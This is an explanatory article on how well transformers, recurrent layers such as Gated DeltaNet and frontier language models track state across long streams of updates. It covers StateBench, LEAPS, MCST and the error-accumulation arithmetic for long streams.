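Transformers can, in theory, do more with soluble streams. The StateBench paper studies an idealised form of attention that uses only the best-matching earlier tokens and averages them if several tie. One layer of this attention can handle overwriting by looking up the most recent write. A counter modulo a prime takes eight layers. The model counts how often each size of increment has occurred, multiplies each count by its size, adds the products and takes the remainder.

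We can track a more complicated soluble monoid by stacking these pieces in the order given by its Krohn–Rhodes decomposition. With k pieces, of which r are counters, the stack has k + 7r layers. The three-letter puzzle has two pieces, both counters, so its stack has 16 layers, however many swaps are in the stream. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the soluble problems are the only finite ones these idealised transformers can solve.

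Counting with attention requires precise numbers because attention computes an average. If 300 of 1,000 tokens match, the average is 0.300, and one more match makes it 0.301. In a text of a million tokens, one more match changes the average by only 0.000001. A model with a fixed number of digits eventually can't represent the difference, so its precision has to grow with the length of the text.

Li and Cotterell found that ordinary softmax attention, the kind real transformers use, can solve only r-trivial problems at fixed precision. If the model uses more precision only in the step where attention adds up its inputs, it can solve some aperiodic problems, but not all. These limits depend on details of the arithmetic. Nowak and colleagues found that with a standard way of adding floating-point numbers, fixed-precision attention can recognise some aperiodic languages too. Nobody yet knows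 whether ordinary attention can solve every soluble problem when its precision grows with the length of the text.

### Why Gated DeltaNet can express more

A recurrent model applies more steps as the stream gets longer, but this helps only if each step can make the right kind of change. The steps in S4 and Mamba, two recurrent designs, are too simple, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* places both in TC0 along with transformers. When a transition is diagonal, for example, each memory cell can keep or rescale its own contents but can't exchange them with another cell.

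Gated DeltaNet (GDN), the recurrent layer in the hybrid models that Ai2 tested, has a matrix S as its memory. At each token it computes

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ.

Here k_t is a key of length 1 that picks out a direction in the memory, v_t is the new value to store, α_t is a gate that can make the whole memory fade, and I is the identity matrix. β_t controls how much of the old value the model removes. With β_t = 1, the model erases the old value completely and writes the new one, as an overwriting update requires.

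An eigenvalue of a transition is the factor by which it scales the memory along some direction. Ignoring the gate, the eigenvalue is 1 − β_t along the key and 1 in all other directions. No eigenvalue is negative if β_t is at most 1, but allowing β_t to reach 2 lets the eigenvalue along the key fall to −1, which flips the sign of the memory's component in that direction.

That reversal can swap two cells in one step. Suppose the memory holds 40 and 20, nothing new is written, and the key is (1, −1)/√2, which measures the difference between the two cells. With β_t = 2, the step reverses the difference and the cells become 20 and 40. If β_t is 1 instead, the step erases the difference and both cells become 30, so the memory no longer shows which shelf held more.

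Merrill and colleagues proved in a separate 2026 paper that GDN with negative eigenvalues can solve the word problem of every finite monoid, including S5, even at fixed precision. The StateBench paper adds that GDN without negative eigenvalues can solve every aperiodic problem and some soluble ones. The second result does not contradict a 2025 theorem by Grazzi and colleagues that rules out parity for models of this kind, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and real computers round.

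The counterexample uses a transition that maps (x, y) to ((16x + 12y)/25, (12x + 9y)/25), with β_t = 1 and no negative eigenvalue. In exact arithmetic, it takes (9, 8) to (9.6, 7.2), and the memory stays there. If the computer rounds every product to a whole number before adding, (9, 8) becomes (6 + 4, 4 + 3) = (10, 7), and the next step returns it to (6 + 3, 5 + 3) = (9, 8). Rounding thus makes the memory alternate between two states, like a light switch being flipped. A few such constructions don't show that GDN without negative eigenvalues can solve all soluble problems, and its exact place in the hierarchy is unknown.

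### How StateBench makes matched streams

Earlier work on architectures concentrated on S5, the group of permutations of five items. The StateBench paper argues that intermediate problems may be closer to what people want models to do, and may already explain the differences between architectures. Many everyday records support the first claim, since addresses get overwritten and account balances go up and down, but few logs consist mainly of swaps.

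Each StateBench problem begins as a general finite stream, which mixes swaps with assignments of new constant values. A program draws the number of constant assignments log-uniformly between 1 and 64. It then makes three easier versions of the same stream. For the soluble version, it replaces each copy from another variable with an addition that produces the same result. For the aperiodic version, it replaces each copy with a direct assignment of the resulting value. For the r-trivial version, it replaces every assignment with one that repeats the variable's initial value.

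For example, suppose that A starts at 4, B at 7 and a temporary variable T at 0, and that a program swaps A and B with the help of T. With N = 10, the four versions are:

| Level | First assignment | Second assignment | Third assignment | Final A, B, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General finite | T ← A | A ← B | B ← T | 7, 4, 4 |
| Soluble | T ← T + 4 | A ← A + 3 | B ← B + 7 | 7, 4, 4 |
| Aperiodic | T ← 4 | A ← 7 | B ← 4 | 7, 4, 4 |
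| R-trivial | T ← 0 | A ← 4 | B ← 7 | 4, 7, 0 |

This design keeps the number of variables, the number of distinct values and the positions of the assignments the same across levels, so none of these can explain a difference in scores. The levels differ in their dependencies, the longest of which has length 0 at the two easier levels, about 21,300 in the soluble streams and 32,100 in the general finite ones.

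The test set has 2,720 samples per condition, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments. The nominal minimum is 8 assignments, but the appendix lists a minimum of 11 and a median of 49. The longest prompt has about 981,000 tokens. The program writes each stream in six text formats. Each stream comes with one correct final state and four incorrect ones, so guessing gives 20% when a model has to choose among them.

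At the hardest level, general finite, only samples with eight or sixteen variables require S5, because swaps among four or fewer variables generate a soluble group. An average over all the general finite samples therefore mixes streams from both sides of the theoretical boundary.

### Models trained directly on the task

To test the theory, Ai2 trained six small models from scratch on StateBench streams of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on streams of up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest in training. Each model had 275 million parameters, and a standard rule for models of that size determined the amount of training data. Two were transformers, one with rotary position encoding (which tells attention how far apart two tokens are) and one without position encoding. The other four were two GDN models and two hybrids, one of each with negative eigenvalues and one without.

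| Model | R-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | Degrades just past training length | Fails past training length | Incomplete even at training length |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | Holds to about 10 times training length | Fails past training length | Incomplete even at training length |
| GDN, no negative eigenvalues | Perfect at all lengths | Perfect at all lengths | Degrades just past training length |
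| GDN, negative eigenvalues | Perfect at all lengths | Perfect at all lengths | Holds to about 10 times training length |
| Hybrids | Near-perfect at all lengths | Near-perfect at all lengths | Last longer with negative eigenvalues |

The results broadly match the theory, but training did not always find a solution that the model could express. One layer of attention is enough for a latch, yet neither transformer maintained perfect accuracy on r-trivial streams. GDN with negative eigenvalues can represent a solution for general finite streams of any length, but the trained model stopped working well at around 2,500 assignments. GDN without negative eigenvalues learned the soluble streams, although theory before this paper suggested that it couldn't even handle parity.

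*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* cites Liu and colleagues (2023), who showed that constant-depth transformers have shortcuts for soluble groups. But trained models tend to learn shortcuts that work at the lengths seen in training and fail on longer sequences.

The tasks in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) included parity, a counter modulo 5 and permutations of three items, all of which correspond to solvable groups. On strings longer than those in training, transformers got at most 0.3% exactly right, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent model, stayed exact. On S5, the permutations of five items, transformers with two and six layers, and one that reused its layers, got at most 14.4% of strings exactly right at length 40, which was within the training range. The TC0 argument can't explain a failure at one fixed length, so these models probably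 failed to learn a solution that a transformer could have represented.

### Pretrained and frontier models

Ai2 tested two models with seven billion parameters that were trained on general text and code, as are the models most people use. They were the transformer Olmo 3 and its hybrid counterpart, which has GDN layers with negative eigenvalues. Ai2 also tested smaller models trained on the same data. Their ordinary training texts had at most 8,000 tokens and their long-context training texts at most 64,000, while the test streams had up to 128,000. Each model's reported score is its best across the six text formats.

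All of these models did well on r-trivial streams except the 275-million-parameter transformer, which fell to chance on streams longer than its ordinary training texts. On aperiodic streams, the two larger models reached only about 90% accuracy, and every model lost some accuracy within 8,000 tokens and much more after that. The small GDN model was still at about 50% beyond 64,000 tokens. On general finite streams, every model was at chance at every length.

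The 7-billion-parameter hybrid therefore failed at a task that a 275-million-parameter hybrid had learned at its training lengths. Both have layers that can represent swaps. The obvious difference besides size is that the small model had trained on StateBench streams. General text and code apparently didn't teach the larger model a method it could use here.

The StateBench paper tested the frontier models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. They had to write out the final state, which is harder than choosing among five options. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic streams, but their accuracy on soluble and general finite streams fell to chance somewhere between about 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chance is close to zero when a model has to write the answer, and the paper describes performance on the hardest problems as near zero.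 It plots these results as curves and does not list exact scores for each model.

The longest StateBench prompts have 12 to 15 tokens per assignment. At that rate, the models' accuracy collapsed somewhere between several hundred and about 5,000 assignments, far fewer than would fit in the million-token windows that developers now advertise.

The limits of TC0 can't account for the failures on soluble streams, because its constant-depth circuits can count and the idealised transformer described above can solve every soluble problem. If a model writes reasoning text, the one-pass limit doesn't apply to its swaps either. The frontier models failed on additions over roughly the same range of lengths as on swaps, so their main obstacle was probably applying a very large number of updates without missing any, rather than the non-commuting structure of S5.

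### Sensitivity and real code

Unlike overwriting, additions and swaps let a change early in the stream affect the answer at the end. StateBench measures this as *sensitivity*, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. If a stream assigns a value to the same variable ten times and each assignment overwrites the last, only the tenth can affect the output, so the sensitivity is 0.1. If each assignment instead adds to the previous value, all ten affect the output and the sensitivity is 1.

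The median sensitivity is 0.08 for both r-trivial and aperiodic streams, 0.76 for soluble streams and 0.75 for general finite ones. This agrees with the theory, in which the number of steps that matter grows in proportion to stream length when updates are periodic, and more slowly when they are aperiodic.

Among general finite streams, the directly trained models did worse on those with higher sensitivity. Ai2 tried training the models on the streams in order of increasing sensitivity, easiest first. This made almost no difference, except that the transformer with rotary encoding improved slightly at lengths it had seen in training.

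Ai2 then measured sensitivity in CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with given inputs and known outputs. It traced the path each function takes on its input and unrolled the loops, counting every repetition as a separate step. Many functions had very low sensitivity, many had very high sensitivity, and the rest were spread out in between. Some real code therefore resembles the streams on which the models failed.

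The comparison doesn't show how much of that code needs the hardest kind of tracking. The medians for soluble and general finite streams are almost identical, so sensitivity doesn't distinguish a running total from a series of swaps. A loop that adds up a list, for example, is highly sensitive but needs only a counter. The CruxEval result is good evidence that models need to handle updates that build on earlier values, but much weaker evidence that they often need to track updates in S5.

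## Building a stream whose answer cannot be quoted

A program can generate an update stream of any length and compute the answer, because it tracks the true state as it writes the text. The few rules behind the seven-step shelf stream could also generate seven thousand steps. It is harder to choose updates and a question that keep a model from scoring well by copying a line or guessing.

### From simulator to answer key

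The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Write a simulator. It stores the state and has a rule for each kind of update, such as adding items to a shelf or swapping two shelves. It also needs a way to deal with impossible updates, such as removing 12 items from a shelf that holds 9.
2. Sample an initial state, for example a random count for each shelf.
3. Sample the updates one at a time, applying each to the simulator before sampling the next. The program then knows what each shelf holds and can avoid impossible updates.
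4. Render each update as a sentence, without giving the resulting count.
5. Replay the updates from the initial state. The final state is the answer key.
6. Choose a question that a model can't answer without tracking the state.

Replaying the stream in step 5 can catch mistakes in the text. The simulator already holds the final state when the sampling ends, so a second program can read the finished sentences and compare its own final state with the simulator's. If the two match, no update went missing when the first program turned its records into English.

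The question fails only if some sentence gives the current value it asks for. In the shelf stream, this would happen if the last update were a recount of shelf A. The question still works if its answer happens to match some other number in the text.

Guessing is harder to rule out. If the additions and removals on a shelf cancel out, a model that ignored every update and gave the opening count would be right. Discarding all such cases would create a new clue, because the opening count would then never be the answer. It is safer to keep them and report how often that guess is correct as a naive baseline, which is the score of a simple guess that ignores most of the stream.

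### Settings to vary separately

A longer stream may be harder for several reasons, and a test designer can distinguish these reasons only if the test allows changing one setting at a time.

| Setting | Example of a change | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entities | 200 shelves instead of 100 | Keeping similar things apart |
| Total updates | 20,000 instead of 10,000 | Searching a longer record |
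| Relevant updates | 200 that affect the answer instead of 100 | The calculation itself |
| Mix of operations | Mostly swaps instead of mostly additions | Combining the updates |
| Filler | Unrelated prose between the updates | Finding the updates |
| Position of the question | After the stream instead of before it | Knowing what to keep |

The mix of operations can even turn the task back into retrieval, as in the easier streams of Ai2's *StateBench* (2026).

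Some tests change several settings together. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCST, a benchmark of short stories about people who move objects around. It has five levels of difficulty. Between levels 2 and 3, the stories gain a person, an object and several more actions, more of the actions are negated, and the people start moving on a grid. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 56.8%, but comparing the two levels can't show which change was responsible. Sar and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments that changed one setting at a time. In one, adding a five-by-five grid lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.2% to 58.4%.

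*Grid-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict how small simulated worlds change, testing them on the same series of events after 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Each longer stream begins with the shorter ones, so a lower score at 64 steps can't be due to a harder opening. At 64 steps, four of the six models solved at most one of 192 problems.

The same benchmark also shows how to check whether a score depends on the particular streams a program happened to generate. After collecting answers on 96 streams, the researchers generated 96 more with new random seeds. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 160 exact answers out of 384 on the first set and 154 on the second. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 103 and 98.

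### The six tasks in LEAPS

The LEAPS test suite has the widest range of state-tracking tasks among these tests, with four synthetic tasks and two that use real software projects. Yen and colleagues at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street released it in October 2026. The mean scores in the table are averaged over all 30 models and all text lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

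| Task | What the model must give | Metric | Naive baseline | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | Positions of three balls after many swaps | F1, in practice the share of balls placed correctly | Random positions | 0.26 |
| Coins | Final counts of three piles | 1 minus the average error divided by 100 | Initial counts | 0.62 |
| Order book | Shares that a new order would trade, and their average price | 1 minus the average of two scaled errors | Quantity and price of the new order | 0.43 |
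| ML development | A command that advances a given goal | Exact match with any valid command | None | 0.36 |
| Code tracking | Three to five lines of a file after many edits | Exact match | Original lines, which score 0 | 0.30 |
| Commit re-ordering | Two neighbouring edits that are in the wrong order | Exact match | A random pair of neighbours | 0.29 |

An order book is a list of offers to buy or sell shares at stated prices. In the LEAPS version, ten simulated traders place and cancel orders, and each has a private estimate of the shares' value that changes after every trade. The text lists the orders and cancellations but not the resulting trades, so the model has to work out which offers are still open.

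Suppose the open offers are to sell 30 shares at 101 and 50 at 102, and a new buyer wants 60 shares at 102 or less. The buyer gets 30 at each price, for an average of 101.50. The naive answer repeats the order, 60 shares at 102. The quantity is correct and the price is off by half the distance between 101 and 102, so the answer scores 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. But when no shares would trade, repeating the order scores zero. A score of 0.75 therefore means little without knowing how often repeating the order would have scored as well.

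The ML development task simulates the command line of someone training several machine-learning models. Each goal specifies a model size, a training dataset, a set of training configurations, some benchmarks and a destination for the finished model. For each goal, the user must train every configuration, inspect the training curves, run the benchmarks, print a table of results and send the best model to its destination, in that order. Commands for different goals alternate in the history, and the language model must give a command that advances a particular goal. Several commands may be valid, so the simulator keeps a list of them all. A random command would almost never be on the list, so the task has no naive baseline.

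### Cups and the number of relevant swaps

In the cups task, there are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. Every update swaps two cups on a randomly chosen table, but the question is about only one table, so about 1% of the swaps are relevant. If each swap takes 12 tokens to describe, a text of 128,000 tokens has room for about 10,700 swaps, of which about 107 are relevant. A text of 8,000 tokens has fewer than seven relevant swaps on average.

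Length in tokens therefore greatly overstates the length of the calculation. No ball ever moves between tables, so a reader could search for the table's number and ignore everything else. This would not work in the shelf stream, where an update to shelf B can later affect shelf A. Even on the right table, a given ball is under one of the two swapped cups only 40% of the time, so following it through 107 swaps takes about 43 moves, which a person could do in a few minutes.

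A model that fails at 128,000 tokens may have missed some of the 107 swaps or applied them incorrectly, and its score doesn't show which. Changing the number of tables would help to separate these problems:

| Tables | Total swaps | Expected swaps on the queried table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 100 |

The first two designs require the same calculation, but the second also requires a search through 10,000 lines. The last two have texts of about the same length, but one has twice as many relevant swaps. Yen and colleagues lengthened the text by adding swaps while keeping 100 tables, so the search and the calculation grew together.

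Giving the initial position of each ball is a poor guess in this task. After r random swaps on a table with five cups, the probability that a particular ball is under its original cup is

p = 1/5 + (4/5) × (1/2)^r.

This gives 60% after one swap, 30% after three and 22.5% after five. By then the guess is barely better than choosing a cup at random, which is right 20% of the time. The mean score of 0.26 in the table is only slightly above that.

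### How a coin count became guessable

The coins task also has 100 tables, each with five piles of 0 to 100 coins. An update adds one coin to a pile, removes one, or swaps two piles. In an early version, 45% of the updates were additions, 45% were removals and 10% were swaps. Yen and colleagues noticed that a model could do very well by answering with the initial counts.

The reason is that additions and removals mostly cancel. Ignoring swaps and the limits of 0 and 100, a pile that has gained or lost one coin n times with equal probability ends up, on average, about

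√(2n/π)

coins away from where it started. For n = 100 this is about 8 coins. The metric divides the error by 100, so the guess scores about 0.92. A model that tracked the pile but missed five of the hundred updates would be off by about two coins and score 0.98. The metric would barely distinguish careful tracking from none at all.

To make the guess worse, Yen and colleagues gave each pile its own probability of gaining a coin instead of losing one. They drew these probabilities from a Beta(5,5) distribution, which is bell-shaped with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Over 100 steps, a pile with a probability of 0.65 gains about 65 coins and loses about 35, so it grows by about 30.

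Across all piles, the variance of the change after n steps is

(10/11)n + (1/11)n².

The first part comes from chance within each pile, and the second from the differences between piles. For n = 100, the variance is 91 + 909 = 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 32 coins and the average distance is about 25. The guess now scores about 0.75. It also gets worse faster as the stream grows, because in a long stream the distance is roughly proportional to n, no longer to its square root.

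The new design makes less difference when a pile has few updates. After 20 steps, the average distance is about 6 coins instead of 3.5, and the guess still scores 0.94. A pile in LEAPS may well have only about 20 steps, because 10,000 updates spread over 500 piles come to 20 each. At that length, the swaps probably lower the guess's score more than the biased probabilities do, since 1,000 swaps would involve each pile about four times.

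If the opening counts were spread evenly between 0 and 100, two piles would differ by 33 coins on average, so answering with the initial count would score only about 0.67 for a pile that had swapped places with another. Answering 50 for every pile would score 0.75 under the same assumption. Yen and colleagues considered using 50 as a baseline but decided against it because the instructions don't include the 100-coin limit on each pile.

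Yen and colleagues also made a version in which 90% of the updates are swaps, instead of 10%. On shorter texts, the four models' scores fell by as much as half. Near 128,000 tokens, the models scored about 0.6 on both versions, below the naive baseline. Yen and colleagues conclude that models handle additions and removals better than swaps.

That would fit the theory about which updates are hard to compose, but the higher share of swaps could also lower the scores in two other ways. A missed addition makes the answer wrong by one coin, whereas a missed swap can make it wrong by dozens. Swaps also increase the number of relevant updates, because on a five-pile table a swap affects a given pile two times in five, compared with one in five for an addition or removal. Tracing one pile back to the start therefore takes about 22% of its table's updates in the main version and 38% in the version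 with more swaps. A fairer comparison would keep the number of relevant updates equal and count only exact answers.

### State tracking beside recall

Yen and colleagues tested five commercial models and 25 models with downloadable weights. They gave each commercial model 50 questions per task, on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, and the open models 300 per task, on texts of up to 128,000. They instructed the models not to rely on code. For comparison, they also gave the models four recall tests: three needle tests from RULER and a lookup task from HELMET, another long-context suite.

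The six tasks have different scales, so Yen and colleagues converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above that task's mean, and averaged the z-scores over the tasks. A perfect score on every task would average about 2.13, based on their published means and standard deviations. In the table, recall is a percentage and state tracking is an average z-score.

| Model | Recall, 8K | Recall, 128K | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K |
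|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | – | – | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 2.04 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 99.8 | 98.8 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 100.0 | 99.1 | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, base | 95.9 | 98.1 | 0.46 | −0.20 |
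| Kimi Linear, instruction-tuned | 99.2 | 98.4 | −0.15 | −0.36 |

The commercial models were close to perfect at 8,000 tokens, which shows they could follow the task instructions and carry out the individual steps. By 128,000 tokens their scores had dropped a long way, although all five were still well above the naive baseline. At 512,000 tokens they remained nearly perfect at recall, but on cups, coins and the order book they often did no better than the baseline, and sometimes did worse.

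The open models fell to the baseline much sooner. At 8,000 tokens, 24 of the 25 beat it. At 128,000 tokens, only four did, while two tied with it and 19 scored lower. Poor recall can't explain all of these failures. Fourteen of the open models still scored above 90% on the recall tests at 128,000 tokens, but eight of those 14 scored below the baseline on state tracking.

A model can do worse than a guess that ignores the updates if it applies some of them wrongly or gives no answer. Some reasoning models ran out of output tokens before answering, so part of the gap comes from missing answers rather than wrong ones. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions or reason at length, often did better than their counterparts that are.

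With 50 questions per task, an exact-match score has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so small differences between the commercial models mean little. LEAPS also predates some stronger models, so its results don't cover the GPT-6 series or Claude Opus 5.5. The StateBench results for those models come from different tasks and can't replace the missing LEAPS results.

### Streams made from real code

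Real records contain updates that nobody would think to put in a simulator, but a model may have seen those records in training. If it has memorised the current version of a well-known file, it can reproduce the right lines without following any edits. Yen and colleagues therefore used commits (recorded sets of edits to a project's files) made to 38 open-source projects between January and May 2026, after the models' training data ended. A model trained later could have seen these commits, but the same program can make a new test from more recent ones.

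For code tracking, the program starts from the first commit of a month. About a fifth of the text shows the files as they were then, and the rest is consecutive commits in order. Git, the software that stores the project's history, can produce the final version of each file, so no one has to label the answers by hand. The questions cover only parts of a file that changed, so copying the original lines always scores zero.

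The answer to a code-tracking question may still be quotable. A commit shows every line it adds in full, so each line of the final file appears somewhere in the text. If one commit wrote all the lines in the answer and no later commit changed them, the model can copy them. The question comes closer to requiring full state tracking when the lines come from different commits, or when later edits moved or removed some of them.

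Commit re-ordering doesn't have this problem, because no line states which commits are out of order. The program looks for two neighbouring commits where the second changes or deletes a line that the first added, and swaps them. For example, one commit might add a line that sets a time limit to 30 seconds, and the next might raise the limit to 60. After the swap, the commit that raises the limit changes a line that doesn't exist yet. If the text contains n commits, a random guess among the neighbouring pairs is right with probability 1/(n − 1), or about 2% for 50 commits.

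The two commits are always adjacent, so a model could find them by comparing each commit with the next, without tracking the state of the whole project. This makes the task a good test of spotting local conflicts in a long history, but a weaker test of whether a model can track state from beginning to end.

With real commits, a researcher also has less control over the settings. Choosing a longer history changes the number of files, the number of relevant edits and the kinds of edit all at once. The cups and coins tasks are less realistic, but a program can vary each of their settings separately.

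### Actions that change nothing

A model might do well on a simulated stream by treating every sentence that mentions an action as a change of state. To catch this, a test can include sentences that mention an action but do not change the state. The simplest kind is a negated action, such as "Emma does not place the book on the shelf."

Sar and colleagues built MCST around sentences describing negated actions. Their program picks each action at random and negates it with a set probability. It writes a sentence for every action but updates the simulator only for those that aren't negated. It then takes the answer from the simulator's final state. The benchmark has 100,847 questions in settings such as offices, hospitals and restaurants. For at least 40% of them, carrying out the negated actions must change the answer. This requirement matters because a negated action would test very little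 if it involved an object that the question isn't about.

In one experiment, they raised the share of negated actions from 0 to 40% and kept the other settings the same.

| Negated actions | GPT-4o | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| 10% | 67.8% | 63.5% |
| 20% | 61.2% | 57.0% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| 40% | 49.3% | 44.8% |

Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional percentage point of negated actions, even though there were fewer updates to track. A story with 20 actions has only 12 real updates when 40% of them are negated. Sar and colleagues classified 500 errors by hand and found that in 47% of them the model had treated a negated action as if it had happened. Explicitly telling models to leave the state unchanged after such actions raised accuracy on negation from 42.3% to only 49.8%.

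Fifteen students who each answered 100 of the questions got 94.3% right, so most of the questions are clear enough for people to answer. The results show that negation can separate careful tracking from pattern matching. But the 14 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results how well the models of late 2026 handle negation. The stories are also limited to 25 actions.

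Negation in MCST always means that an action didn't take place. Sar and colleagues left out sentences such as "he did not arrive on time", where the reader learns something about the state from the negation itself. A test could also include attempts that fail, such as someone trying to take an item from an empty shelf. A model would need to know the current state to tell whether such an update had any effect, whereas it can spot the word "not" without tracking anything.

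Controls like these work only if the text matches what happened in the simulator. One sample question in the MCST paper has Emma start at position (5, 5), repeats that sentence, and then adds that she does not move one step east. The listed answer is (5, 7), although nothing in the text moves her from (5, 5). This may be a misprint in the paper rather than a fault in the benchmark, but a program that replayed the sentences would have caught it.

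## How small errors accumulate over many updates

A model that handles single updates almost perfectly can still get the final state wrong most of the time if the stream is long enough. How fast its accuracy falls as the stream gets longer depends on how often it makes mistakes and how later updates affect those mistakes.

### The simplest model

Suppose that T updates affect the answer and that the model applies each one correctly with probability p. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent and that nothing ever undoes one. The final state is then right only if all T updates go right, which has probability

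p × p × … × p = p^T.

With p = 0.999, this is 37% after 1,000 updates. If we write ε for the error rate 1 − p, then p^T is close to e^(−εT), so accuracy is about 37% whenever we expect one mistake per stream. The exponential is also an upper limit, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves. Solving p^T = s for T gives the length at which accuracy falls to s:

T = ln s / ln p.

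For p = 0.999 and s = 0.5, that length is about 693 updates.

| Error rate per update | After 100 updates | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | Length at which accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | about 0% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 69,314 |

To be right 90% of the time after 10,000 updates, a model can make only about one error per 95,000 updates. A test of a few hundred single updates could hardly distinguish the models in the last two rows, but they would score 37% and 90% on streams of 10,000 updates.

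### When mistakes vanish or cancel

An overwrite erases any mistake in the value it replaces, so the count of updates starts again. Suppose that 1% of the updates to a shelf are recounts and p is still 0.999. The current count is right if the model applied the latest update correctly and that update either was a recount or changed a count that was already right. If c is the probability of a correct count and w is the share of recounts, c settles where

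c = p(w + (1 − w)c).

Here that is about 91%, however long the stream becomes.

Recounting one shelf doesn't correct a miscounted pile that has moved to another. In the seven-step shelf stream, a mistake in a pile's count at step 1 remains after shelf A is recounted at step 4, because the first swap has already moved that pile to shelf B.

The exponent should therefore be the number of updates that can still affect the answer. The median sensitivities in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* were 0.08 for overwriting streams and 0.76 for streams with additions, which suggest exponents of about 80 and 760 for a stream of 1,000 assignments. With an error rate of one in 1,000 updates, accuracy would be about 92% and 47%, respectively.

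Mistakes can also cancel. If a model misses each flip of a light switch with probability ε, it gets the final position right whenever it has missed an even number of flips. The probability of this is

(1 + (1 − 2ε)^T) / 2,

which is 57% after 1,000 flips with ε = 0.001, and never falls below 50%. Swaps are less forgiving when there are many possible arrangements. A swap applied to two different arrangements leaves them different, so only another mistake can turn a wrong arrangement back into the right one.

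*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to applying the simple formula to every token a model writes. It argues that only k of the n tokens are decisive and that the rest rarely go wrong, so that

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for decisive and other tokens. If k grows more slowly than n, accuracy falls more slowly too. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary prose, but it helps less with a stream of additions or swaps, where every relevant update is decisive and k grows with the stream.

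The formula also assumes that the model processes the updates in order. A model that reconstructs the answer at query time keeps no running state that an error at step 1 could corrupt. It fails when it overlooks a relevant update, which becomes more likely as the text fills with similar lines, or when it combines the updates wrongly. We could still fit p to its scores, but the fitted value wouldn't be the reliability of any actual step. Many current models may work this way, since Yen and colleagues found nearly the same order-book scores when they listed the actions from last to first.

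### Sinha and colleagues' running sums

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models can keep up an easy task. They wanted to measure how well a model executes a plan, without also testing whether it could devise the plan or knew the necessary facts. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 12 and the next word is worth −30, the correct reply is −18.

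The main experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, with one word per turn and no reasoning text. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that had done equally well on the first turn. When the per-update accuracy p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of updates a model can manage. The illusion in the title is that an improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a short test, even though it moves the 50% point from 69 updates to 138.

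The models looked up values and added two numbers almost perfectly when either was the whole task, so neither skill was the difficulty. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell much faster when they had to look up each number and keep the total.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning text, no model they tried got past six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. With reasoning text, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one mistake in about 9,750 additions.

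A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so in principle a model could add many of them in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, where order matters. Without reasoning text, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, but with it they again did much better.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models' error rate rose as the running-sum task went on, whereas p^T assumes it stays constant. The growing length of the text could have caused the rise, as could the models' earlier wrong answers in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't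 automatically make later replies count as wrong.

When all the earlier replies were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies rose, even for these models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

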